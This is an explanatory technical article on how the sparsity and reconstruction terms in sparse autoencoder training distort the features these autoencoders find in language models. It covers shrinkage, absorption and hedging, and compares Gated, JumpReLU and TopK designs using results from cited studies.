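# How sparsity training distorts the features that sparse autoencoders find

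## What a sparse autoencoder is trained to do

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a learned list, which can contain millions. Researchers then look at the inputs where each direction appears, give it a label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "transit infrastructure", and treat the labelled directions as the concepts the larger network uses. The method is attractive because researchers don't have to specify in advance which concepts to look for.

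A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input accurately and sparsely, which means using few directions or using them weakly. The training objective does not include matching the larger network's own concepts, because nobody has a list of those concepts to compare against. Researchers hope the match will come as a by-product, but often it does not. Some failures come from the sparsity term in the objective. Others come from the reconstruction term, when the autoencoder has too little capacity for everything in the data and can lower its error by using one direction to represent several concepts.

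### Concepts as directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each layer computes a list of numbers for every token. This list, called the activation vector, is an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. The individual entries, called neurons, seldom have a single meaning. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an early demonstration of sparse autoencoders by the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

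The linear representation hypothesis puts the meaning in directions instead, which need not line up with any neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the version that most later work cites. If concepts 1, 2, 3 and so on have directions f₁, f₂, f₃ and are present with strengths a₁, a₂, a₃, then the activation vector is

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

with most of the strengths equal to zero on any one input. At the token "Canada", to take an example from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, the vector might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". A *feature*, in the sense used from here on, is a concept that the network itself represents in this way.

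Researchers have not settled how far the hypothesis holds. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Counterexamples to the strong form include the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. Many cases support the weak form, including the sentiment of film reviews and the latitude and longitude of places, but evidence for one feature in one model does not establish it for other features or models. Most work with sparse autoencoders assumes that directions are the right thing to look for.

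A network can represent more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition, and their smallest example fits five features into two dimensions. If the features are active most of the time, the toy network keeps the two most important ones at right angles and drops the rest. If they are rarely active, it can keep all five, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. These directions overlap, so when feature 1 is active with strength 1, the projection onto each neighbouring direction is 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), even though neither neighbouring feature is active. A small threshold removes this interference.

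Two active features are harder to identify. If the corners are numbered 1 to 5 in order, and features 1 and 3 are both active with strength 1, their sum points exactly along feature 2, with length 0.62. Feature 2 alone, active with strength 0.62, would produce the same vector. A preference for fewer active features selects feature 2, which is probably right if features are rare and independent, but probably wrong if 1 and 3 tend to occur together. Exact coincidences like this are much less of a problem in real activation spaces, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but preferring sparse explanations relies on the same assumption there.

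### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns the activation vector x into a longer list of numbers z, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. E is a matrix of learned weights, and b and c are learned offsets. Each of the n units in the middle is a *latent*. Latent i has a row of E, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction dᵢ, which it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation zᵢ. The set of all decoder directions is the *dictionary*, n is its *width*, and *L0* is the average number of latents active per input. Many papers, including the two by Anthropic in this section, also call the latents "features", which makes it awkward to ask whether the latents match the features.

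The width normally exceeds the number of activation dimensions, because under superposition there are more features than dimensions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations.

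Training adjusts all the weights to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity term, weighted by λ. In the classic version, S(z) is the *L1 penalty*, the sum z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ. A value of λ from one paper means little in another, because its effect depends on how each team scales the activations and whether it sums or averages the squared error.

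Without some control on the length of decoder directions, training could drive the L1 penalty towards zero and leave just as many latents active, by shrinking activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. For example, if a latent's activation falls from 4 to 0.004 while its decoder direction grows from length 1 to 1,000, the reconstruction stays the same, but the latent's contribution to the penalty falls from 4 to 0.004. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by holding every decoder direction to unit length. Templeton and colleagues leave the lengths free and multiply each activation by the length of its direction inside the penalty, which works equally well.

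### A price or a budget

The L1 penalty grows in proportion to activation strength, so a latent firing at 10 is penalized ten times as much as one firing at 1. Researchers usually want few active latents, whatever their strength. An L0 penalty matches that goal directly because it adds the same amount for every latent that fires. But each latent's contribution to the count jumps from 0 to 1 when it starts firing and is flat everywhere else, so gradient-based training has no slope to follow. L1 has a slope, so it became the usual substitute. However, it also pulls every active latent towards zero, including the ones that should be strong, an effect called shrinkage.

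The alternative is to limit the number of active latents directly. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a paper from OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) keep the k largest latents on each input and set the rest to zero. The loss in this design, called TopK, is only the reconstruction error, with no sparsity term. A variant called BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated token can have more active latents than a simple one.

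Researchers either tune the penalty coefficient λ until the number of active latents, L0, looks reasonable, or set L0 directly as a fixed limit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso stress that somebody chooses L0 either way, and the usual practice has been to treat the choice as a matter of taste between sparser and more accurate dictionaries. An unnecessary active latent increases the penalty in the first method, while in the second it takes a place that another latent could have used to reduce the error.

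### Correlated features and hierarchies

Features in real data do not occur independently of one another, which makes a sparse autoencoder's task much harder. Some features are correlated. Elhage and colleagues give the example of an image classifier, in which fur, ears and eyes tend to appear together, as do corners, windows and doors. Other features are anti-correlated, meaning that they appear together less often than they would by chance. For example, a passage that mentions Harry Potter is unlikely to be about French poetry. Most pairs of specific topics are probably anti-correlated, because a text is about one thing at a time.

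A hierarchy is a stricter relation. Every golden retriever is a dog, so a "golden retriever" feature should be active only where "dog" is, though "dog" can be active without it. Siblings often exclude each other, as "dog" and "bird" do when the text describes a single animal. Parent and child features are therefore positively correlated, while siblings are often negatively correlated.

Training can therefore use fewer latents by combining features that often occur together. If windows nearly always come with doors, one latent pointing between the window and door directions reconstructs most buildings fairly well, while representing the two features separately takes two latents. When an autoencoder has too few latents to keep the features apart, this mixing is called hedging.

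The larger network may also have mixed features itself. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, correlated features lie at right angles if there is room. With less room they lie close together, and with even less they merge into a single direction halfway between them. A "window-and-door" latent could therefore accurately represent a network that has only the merged direction. We can't distinguish this case from a failure of the autoencoder by looking at the latent alone.

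### Data with known features

There is no list of a language model's true features to check against, so researchers use indirect tests. A common one is *sparse probing*, which measures how well one latent or a handful of them can predict a labelled concept. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, typically on subjects such as sentiment or the language of a text. They fitted a simple classifier to each latent separately and recorded the best result per task. They acknowledge that the test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. It may also be too easy to pass. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose encoder or decoder was fixed at random values, or held close to them, throughout training. The restricted versions scored 0.69 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

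Experimenters can test a sparse autoencoder on synthetic data, where the correct features are known. The experimenter picks a set of directions, the *true features*, and decides how often each is active, how strongly, and together with which others. A program adds up the active directions to make artificial activation vectors, and the autoencoder trains only on these vectors. The experimenter then compares each decoder direction with the true features, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

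An autoencoder can capture most of the variance in its input and still miss most of the true features, and the variance figure alone would not reveal this. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave the autoencoders exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. In the more realistic version of the test, a few features were common and most were very rare. All four designs they tried captured about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and TopK recovered 43%. Rarity does not fully explain the failures, since BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 features even when all were equally frequent, while TopK found almost every one. Twenty active features is a lot for 100 dimensions, so these percentages should not be read as estimates for language models.

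Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) call *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark with 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, a "controlled lower-bound test". Its features are directions by construction, and it includes correlation, hierarchy and superposition. A design that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a language model, where the same difficulties arise and the features may not even be directions. Success is much weaker evidence about how a design will perform on a language model, because no one knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they correlate, so the benchmark's settings are guesses. Its listed limitations also include phenomena that nobody has thought to model.

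One known omission is useful overlap between features. Synthetic directions are usually random or as close to perpendicular as possible, so any overlap between them is just noise. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress lists of the words occurring in internet text. The networks arranged correlated features so that their overlap helped the reconstruction. This produced clusters of related meanings and circular structures like those found in real language models, but absent from data with randomly placed directions.

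Experiments on synthetic data can show that a training objective is enough to produce a given distortion, but not how common that distortion is in language models or whether it causes an autoencoder trained on a language model's activations to perform poorly.

### A lower loss for the wrong dictionary

Better optimization won't always help a sparse autoencoder find the true features, because the correct dictionary can have a higher loss than an incorrect one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this in *Sparse but Wrong*, using synthetic data with 50 true features, of which 11 were active on average. They trained one autoencoder with L0 set to 5 and built another by hand, copying the true features into its encoder and decoder and holding it to the same L0. On 100,000 samples, the hand-built autoencoder had a squared error of 4.88, while the trained one had an error of 2.73 even though its latents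 mixed correlated features together.

For every sparse autoencoder design, we should ask on which data, and at which width and L0, a wrong dictionary scores better on the training objective than the right one. Gao and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a dictionary of unlimited width could hold a separate direction for every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent at a time, but it would contain no structure.

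In the experiment with 50 features, the reconstruction error favours mixing. Five latents cannot account for eleven features, and directions that blend several features cover more of the total than directions that each represent one. The sparsity term distorts features in a different way. Suppose the dictionary has room for both "dog" and "golden retriever". The correct reconstruction of a golden retriever uses two latents. If the retriever latent's decoder direction also includes the "dog" direction, that latent alone gives the same vector, and the "dog" latent does not need to fire. The reconstruction is sparser and equally accurate, but the "dog" latent now fails to fire on golden retrievers, which researchers call absorption.

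*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reports that absorption comes from the sparsity loss and gets worse as the dictionary gets wider, while hedging comes from the reconstruction loss and gets worse as the dictionary gets narrower. This distinction is less clear for designs with a budget, which have no sparsity term. In those designs, a latent that absorbs its parent frees a place for another latent, which lowers reconstruction error. Changing the width does not get rid of both problems, since a narrower dictionary with less absorption will have more hedging.

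## How the L1 penalty shrinks activations

Shrinkage is the simplest distortion to analyse, because the L1 penalty weakens activations even when there is only one feature and the autoencoder already has the right direction for it. Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey analysed the effect in February 2024 and called it feature suppression. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) credits them with raising awareness of it.

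### One feature and one latent

Suppose the activation vectors have d dimensions and contain a single feature, which has strength g whenever it is present. The autoencoder has one latent, with a decoder direction of length 1 that points exactly along the feature. Training only has to find the latent's activation a on inputs that contain the feature. Wright and Sharkey divide the squared error by d and write c for the L1 coefficient, so the loss on such an input is

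(a − g)²/d + c·a

The slope of this expression with respect to a is 2(a − g)/d + c, which equals zero at

a = g − cd/2

The best activation is therefore below the true strength for any positive c. Near a = g the error term is almost flat, so reducing a slightly adds very little error, while the penalty falls at a constant rate. The formula subtracts the same amount, cd/2, from strong and weak features. If g is smaller than cd/2, the result would be negative. ReLU cannot output negative values, so the best activation is zero and the latent never fires.

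The feature's frequency does not matter in this calculation. If the feature is present on a fraction p of inputs, p multiplies both terms of the average loss and cancels out.

Wright and Sharkey trained their autoencoders with d = 512 and c = 0.002, which makes the subtracted amount 0.512. A feature of strength 5 would shrink to 4.488, a loss of about 10%. A feature of strength 1 would shrink to 0.488, losing about half, and one of strength 0.5 would drop to zero. The loss given earlier does not divide by d, so its subtracted amount is λ/2. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use that version in an example where λ = 1 turns a feature of strength 1 into an activation of 1/2.

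These figures illustrate the mechanism but don't show what happens to a particular latent in a language model, because real latents overlap. If two active features have directions with a cosine similarity of r, the activations that minimize the training loss are each too low by 0.512/(1 + r). At r = 0.3, each is too low by 0.39. The two shortfalls point partly the same way and add up to a larger reconstruction error, which limits how far the activations shrink. At r = −0.3, the shortfalls partly cancel, and each activation is too low by 0.73.

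### The Lasso parallel

Statisticians have known about this effect for decades from the Lasso ("least absolute shrinkage and selection operator"), a regression method that Robert Tibshirani named in 1996. It predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of candidate variables and penalizes the absolute values of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero.

With the dictionary fixed, finding the best latent activations for one input is a Lasso problem with non-negative weights. The input's activation vector is the outcome, the decoder directions are the candidate variables, and the latent activations are the weights. A Lasso solver adjusts the weights over many rounds for each input. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the encoder as a learned function that approximates the solver's answer in a single step.

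When the candidate directions are perpendicular, the Lasso solution is given by soft thresholding, which moves each weight from its best unpenalized fit towards zero by a fixed amount and sets it to zero if it would change sign. The one-feature formula is an example. Because the threshold equals the amount subtracted, raising the penalty to remove more weak interference also subtracts more from every strong activation. A penalty on the number of active latents would instead produce hard thresholding, which leaves activations above the threshold unchanged.

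The old remedy is to use the Lasso only to select variables, then re-estimate their weights by ordinary least squares, without the penalty. *Least squares after model selection in high-dimensional sparse models* (2010), by Belloni and Chernozhukov, proves that the refitted estimates converge at least as fast as the Lasso's and are less biased. This holds even when the Lasso misses some relevant variables.

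Another remedy, the adaptive Lasso, penalizes large weights less than small ones. Chaudhry and colleagues adapt it to autoencoders by keeping a running average of each latent's activation and lowering the penalty for latents with a high average. But the average includes inputs on which the latent is inactive, so a latent that rarely activates can get a heavy penalty even if its activations are strong when they occur. They also penalize squared activations to make training more stable, and this penalty shrinks activations too.

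### Refitting autoencoders on Pythia-70m

Wright and Sharkey tested the effect on Pythia-70m, a six-layer language model with 70 million parameters. They trained an autoencoder with 2,048 latents on the output of each layer, making six passes over 100 million tokens of web text. About 13 to 80 latents were active per token, depending on the layer. The reconstructed activation vectors were on average 84% to 89% as long as the originals in layers 1 to 5, and almost exactly as long in layer 6.

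Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with no bias in its overall scale still produces short outputs if it misses part of the input, so short outputs alone are not sufficient evidence of shrinkage. For instance, if the squared error equals 20% of the average squared length of the input, the outputs will be about 89% as long as the inputs even without shrinkage. The lengths in Pythia-70m could therefore reflect missing features as well as weak activations.

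Wright and Sharkey's fix provides better evidence because it removes the penalty without changing which latents are active. They froze the trained encoder, added a scale factor for each latent between the encoder and decoder, and then trained the scale factors and decoder on reconstruction error alone. This applies the statistical method of refitting after selection, with the encoder selecting the latents. The table shows the results by layer.

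| Layer | Output length relative to input, before | After | Fall in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 10% |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12% |

The squared error fell by 8.8% on average. Wright and Sharkey also ran the language model with the reconstructions in place of its own activations and measured its perplexity, which rises as its predictions of the next token get worse. The repair removed 24% of the extra perplexity that the original autoencoders caused. Continuing to train the original autoencoders with the penalty still in place reduced the error by 0.2% and the extra perplexity by 0.5%, so extra training alone does not explain these gains.

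Layer 6 improved as much as any other layer, although its reconstructions already had the right length. A reconstruction can have the right length even when individual activations are wrong, because some can be too small while others are too large. About three quarters of the extra perplexity remained after the repair, so most of it came from something that retraining the decoder could not fix.

Wright and Sharkey also tried retraining parts of the encoder without the penalty, but every version sharply increased the number of active latents, even when they adjusted only the encoder's offsets. Only the penalty had kept latents inactive when activating them would slightly reduce the error. Without it, lower firing thresholds improved the reconstruction. Freezing the encoder prevents this, but also preserves any mistakes it learned while the penalty was active.

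### Firing frequency and regression dilution

According to the one-feature formula, every latent should have lost the same amount of activation. Weak latents should therefore need larger scale factors to repair them than strong ones, and how often a latent fires should make no difference. Wright and Sharkey checked this in layer 5, leaving out latents that almost never fired.

The prediction that weaker latents would need proportionally more correction was mostly right. The correction factor had a correlation of −0.71 with the logarithm of a latent's average strength. When the correction was measured as an added amount instead of a factor, the correlation almost disappeared (−0.08), as expected if the penalty subtracts a constant.

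The prediction about frequency was wrong. The correction factor correlated with the logarithm of firing frequency at 0.79, and still at 0.65 after controlling for strength. Frequent latents needed more correction than rare ones, which a theory of isolated features cannot explain.

Wright and Sharkey discuss another effect that depends on frequency, called regression dilution. Random noise in a predictor flattens the best-fitting slope. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true signal, the slope falls to 80% of its correct value. A latent's activation is noisy in this sense because its encoder row also picks up some of the other features with overlapping directions. These accidental activations make up a larger share of the total for a rare feature, so the dilution should be worse.

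Regression dilution and shrinkage both lead to underestimates, but shrinkage comes from the penalty and should stop when the penalty is gone, while dilution comes from noise in the encoder and would occur even without a penalty. Retraining the decoder cannot remove that noise, so Wright and Sharkey did not expect dilution to affect the corrections. It may still have done so, though they did not test this. The new scale factors are a least-squares fit to noisy activations, and noise would lower them most for rare latents, which would produce a correlation in the observed direction.

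*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder made of one linear step and a simple nonlinearity cannot recover the correct activations for every sparse input, even when a better algorithm could. For example, if 16 features share 8 dimensions, the linear step produces 16 numbers that can vary in only 8 independent ways, and applying ReLU to each number separately cannot fully separate the features.

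They also measured the gap on synthetic data with those dimensions and three active features per input. In one test they trained encoders directly on the correct activations. Adding a hidden layer to the standard encoder raised the correlation between its output and the correct activations by about 0.1. Shrinkage cannot have caused this difference, because the test used no sparsity penalty.

### Chess, Othello and a larger language model

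Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced a measure of shrinkage, γ (gamma), that avoids the problem with comparing lengths. It is 1 divided by the single factor that best rescales all of an autoencoder's reconstructions to fit the inputs. A γ of 1 means no overall bias, while 0.8 means the reconstructions fit best when made 25% larger. Missing features do not by themselves push γ below 1.

On Gemma-7B, a Google language model with about 7 billion parameters, shrinkage was generally worse in sparser autoencoders. At layer 20, γ was 0.77 for an autoencoder with about 10 active latents per token and 0.87 for one with about 46. Both kept more than 90% of their latents in use. Some other runs at the same layer, in which most latents had stopped firing, had γ values close to 1, and one had a value of 2.18. A γ near 1 therefore does not prove that an autoencoder is working well.

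Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, applied the measure to two small language models, one trained on transcripts of chess games and the other on transcripts of Othello games. Both models had 512-dimensional activations, and the autoencoders had 4,096 or 8,192 latents. Typical values of γ were about 0.98 for chess and 0.80 for Othello, although the paper does not tie these figures to one training method. The two language models had the same architecture, so shrinkage evidently depends on more than the number of dimensions. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that differences between the models or the data may be responsible.

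The cd/2 formula does not apply directly to the standard autoencoders in this experiment, because their loss uses the length of the error vector instead of its square. With a single feature and λ below 1, this loss produces no shrinkage, because reducing the activation by some amount increases the error by the same amount but lowers the penalty by only λ times that amount. Shrinkage returns when the autoencoder fails to reconstruct other parts of the input, and it grows with the remaining error. If that error has length R and is perpendicular to the feature, the activation is too small by λR/√(1 − λ²), which is about 0.5 when λ = 0.1 and R = 5.

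Karvonen and colleagues reduced shrinkage by changing the shape of the penalty during training. They raised each activation in the penalty to a power p, which started at 1 and fell gradually to 0.2. When p is low, the penalty pushes activations near zero strongly toward zero but has little effect on large ones. This reduced shrinkage about as much as Gated autoencoders do, which apply the penalty only to the decision whether a latent fires.

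### Why rescaling is not enough

Shrinkage makes reconstructions less useful as substitutes for the original activations. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that shrinkage can lower "loss recovered", a score that compares the language model's performance on the reconstructions with its performance when zeros replace the activations. Experiments that run the model on reconstructed activations then include errors unrelated to the latent under study.

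Shrinkage also distorts comparisons between latents. In the one-feature calculation, features of strength 5 and 1 produce activations of 4.488 and 0.488, so a ratio of 5 to 1 appears as more than 9 to 1. Features below a threshold strength disappear, so a feature that is slightly above the threshold in a base model and slightly below it in the chat version can appear to exist only in the base model.

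Multiplying all the activations by one number cannot undo a subtraction. The strong feature in this example needs a factor of 1.11 and the weak one a factor of 2.05. If the two are equally common and perpendicular, a single factor of about 1.125 minimizes the squared error and gives activations of 5.05 and 0.55. This removes the overall bias, bringing γ to 1, but the weak feature's activation is still only slightly more than half its true strength.

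Using a separate factor for each latent helps more, but the correct factor still changes when a feature's strength varies between inputs. Adding 0.512 back to every active latent would work in the one-feature case, but in a real autoencoder it would also raise an accidental activation of 0.01 to 0.522. No correction of this kind can restore a feature whose latent did not fire.

The penalty also seems to affect the directions an autoencoder learns. Wright and Sharkey reduced the error by 6.0% and the extra perplexity by 15.6% when they retrained only the scale factors, and by 8.8% and 24% when they also retrained the decoder. The decoder directions moved only slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 between old and new, but the change improved the reconstruction.

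Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this on a language model with a single layer. They froze an ordinary L1 autoencoder and trained a scale factor and an offset for each latent to correct the activation sizes. This removed the shrinkage as measured by γ but closed only a small part of the performance gap to a Gated autoencoder. They concluded that the rest of the gap came from the Gated autoencoder's better encoder and decoder directions. In a toy model from Bal's *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), however, correcting activation sizes closed 91% of the error gap, so the relative damage from wrong sizes and wrong directions varies with the setting. Where the directions are wrong, rescaling makes the activation sizes more accurate, but the latents may still not match the network's features.

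## Gated, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders

An ordinary encoder uses one number per latent to determine both whether the latent fires and how strongly, so a penalty meant to keep latents off also weakens the ones that stay on. Gated, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders all separate selecting which latents fire from estimating how strongly they fire.

ReLU is part of the problem. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), which introduced JumpReLU autoencoders, describes what happens to a latent's pre-activation, the number the encoder computes before applying ReLU. The pre-activation may be high when the feature is present and low, but not always negative, when it is absent. ReLU lets the small positive values through as false positives. Lowering the encoder offset removes them, but it also reduces every correct activation by the same amount.

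### One vector through three activation functions

Suppose an autoencoder has four latents with perpendicular, unit-length decoder directions and matching encoder rows. An activation vector produces the pre-activations 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The first two values are the strengths of the features that latents 1 and 2 represent, and the other two come from features that have no latent of their own.

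| Activation function | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no offset | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| ReLU, offset −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Without an offset, ReLU reconstructs the vector perfectly but activates two latents whose features are absent. An L1 penalty with λ = 1 lowers each activation by λ/2, so the best offset is −0.5. With that offset, ReLU selects the right two latents but makes both too weak. JumpReLU and TopK select the same two latents without changing their values, so their only error comes from the small values they drop.

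JumpReLU and TopK give the same result here only because the vector contains two features. JumpReLU compares each pre-activation with a threshold, so the number of active latents varies between inputs, while TopK with k = 2 always keeps two.

### Gated autoencoders

The Gated design comes from an earlier paper with the same lead author. Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave each latent two paths through the encoder, one for the choice and one for the size:

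gateᵢ = eᵢ·(x − c) + bᵢ

sizeᵢ = ReLU(sᵢ · eᵢ·(x − c) + mᵢ)

zᵢ = sizeᵢ if gateᵢ is above zero, and 0 otherwise

Both paths use the same encoder row eᵢ, but each has its own offset (bᵢ and mᵢ), and the size path also has a positive scale factor sᵢ. The design therefore adds only two parameters per latent. Giving the two paths separate encoder rows made the results slightly worse.

A gate switches abruptly from closed to open, and this jump provides no slope for training. The reconstruction error therefore can't tell the optimizer whether to open a gate, and the loss needs two more terms:

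loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (ReLU(gate₁) + … + ReLU(gateₙ)) + ‖x − x̂′‖²

The middle term is an L1 penalty on the positive gate values, which alone would favour closing every gate. The last term, an auxiliary loss, counteracts this by penalising the error in a second reconstruction of the input, x̂′, which uses the positive gate values in place of the sizes.

In effect, the gate path is an ordinary L1 autoencoder inside the larger one. Its values still shrink, but they affect the output only through whether they are positive. In the four-latent example with λ = 1, the gate values would be 2.5 and 0.7, while the size path could still output 3.0 and 1.2. The gate still stays closed for features weaker than λ/2.

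The auxiliary reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so its shrunken values cannot influence the decoder directions. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues let the auxiliary loss train the decoder too, performance fell. The loss is essential at least in the variant that *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* introduces, where latents can take negative as well as positive values. Removing it from that variant left 98% of latents dead (they never fired) and only about two active per input.

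A second reconstruction increases the compute needed for a training step by up to 50%. To compensate, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ordinary autoencoders in their comparisons 50% more latents.

### JumpReLU and the threshold's missing gradient

With shared encoder rows, a Gated autoencoder is mathematically the same as one with a single path and a threshold of mᵢ − sᵢbᵢ for each latent. JumpReLU autoencoders learn that threshold directly. If pᵢ is the pre-activation of latent i and θᵢ its threshold, then

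zᵢ = pᵢ if pᵢ is above θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active latents)

With the L0 penalty, keeping an activation of size a in the four-latent example lowers the squared error by a² and adds λ to the penalty, so keeping it reduces the total loss when a is larger than √λ. With λ = 0.25, the best threshold is 0.5. The value 1.2 stays because it lowers the error by 1.44, while 0.4 is set to zero because it would lower the error by only 0.16, which is less than λ.

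This threshold is hard to find by gradient descent because the L0 penalty provides no gradient, and the reconstruction error provides none for the threshold. A tiny change in θᵢ usually affects neither, because no pre-activation in the batch lies between the old and new thresholds.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues got round this by considering the average loss over all possible inputs. This average changes smoothly, because raising the threshold slightly turns the latent off on a small fraction of inputs. They derived its slope:

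slope = (Rᵢ − λ) · ρᵢ(θᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is the average increase in squared error from turning latent i off when its pre-activation is exactly at the threshold, and ρᵢ(θᵢ) is the density of pre-activations at that point. Training raises the threshold when these borderline activations reduce the error by less than λ, which makes the slope negative, and lowers it when they reduce the error by more. L0 settles where the two effects balance, rather than being fixed in advance.

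JumpReLU training estimates the slope from a batch with a straight-through estimator, which computes the output with the real function but substitutes an artificial slope when computing gradients. The substitute spreads the vertical step from inactive to active over a window of width ε around the threshold, with a slope of 1/ε inside the window and zero outside. When the threshold rises past a latent's pre-activation, the count of active latents falls by 1 and the latent's output falls by θᵢ, so inside the window their artificial derivatives with respect to the threshold are −1/ε and −θᵢ/ε.

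The resulting gradient for a batch of N inputs is the sum of (error increase − λ) over the inputs inside the window, divided by Nε. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prove that this is a standard statistical estimate of the true slope, known as a kernel density estimate. A small ε makes the estimate noisy because few inputs fall inside the window, while a large ε biases it by including activations that are not borderline. They scaled the activation vectors to an average squared length of 1 and used ε = 0.001.

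A window this narrow can leave a rare latent's threshold with very few gradient updates. Suppose one input in a thousand has a pre-activation within 0.1 of the threshold, with the values spread evenly over that range. A batch of 4,096 inputs would contain about four of them, but only one batch in fifty would have any inside the window of width 0.001. In the other batches, only optimizer momentum could move the threshold.

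The L0 penalty trains only the thresholds. The encoder rows, offsets and decoder directions get gradients only from the reconstruction error, so the loss does not push activations to be smaller. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compare this with TopK, where a fixed rule enforces sparsity and all the weights train on reconstruction.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested JumpReLU on Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters, using autoencoders with about 131,000 latents. At the same L0, JumpReLU disturbed the language model's predictions less than Gated, and about as much as TopK or slightly less. They had five people rate 405 latents for interpretability, and the three designs got similar ratings. They call JumpReLU a "mild improvement" over the existing methods.

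JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders also had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated autoencoders had. Such latents tend to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of each dictionary. Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected that a modified loss could reduce their number, but acknowledged that JumpReLU might then lose its reconstruction advantage over Gated.

Anthropic published its own method for training JumpReLU autoencoders in January 2025. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, the method came without sample code, benchmarks or a theoretical justification, and researchers largely ignored it. Few people had used JumpReLU, according to the post,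 because BatchTopK was much easier to train and had a comparable reputation. The post recommends Anthropic's method to anyone who has given up on JumpReLU, and notes that SAELens, a software library for training sparse autoencoders, now supports it.

### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK replaces both the penalty and the thresholds with a rule that keeps only the k largest pre-activations. Gao and colleagues adopted the idea from a 2013 design by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey:

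z = TopK(E(x − c))

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

With no penalty in the loss, a smaller activation gains nothing unless it improves the reconstruction.

In a TopK autoencoder, a latent that is never among the k largest receives no gradient, so it may stay off for the rest of training. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not fired for 10 million tokens, and found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They initialized each latent's encoder row to point in the same direction as its decoder vector, and added a small auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. With both changes, only 7% of latents died in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents.

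An autoencoder also adapts to the k it trains with. When Gao and colleagues raised k after training, reconstruction improved at values slightly above the original but became substantially worse at higher ones. Training with a second reconstruction loss, computed with four times as many active latents and given one eighth of the weight, fixed this but slightly increased the error at the original k.

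They also acknowledged that using exactly k latents for every token is probably not ideal, and that limiting the average would be better. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) did this by keeping the n × k largest activations in a batch of n inputs, regardless of which inputs they came from.

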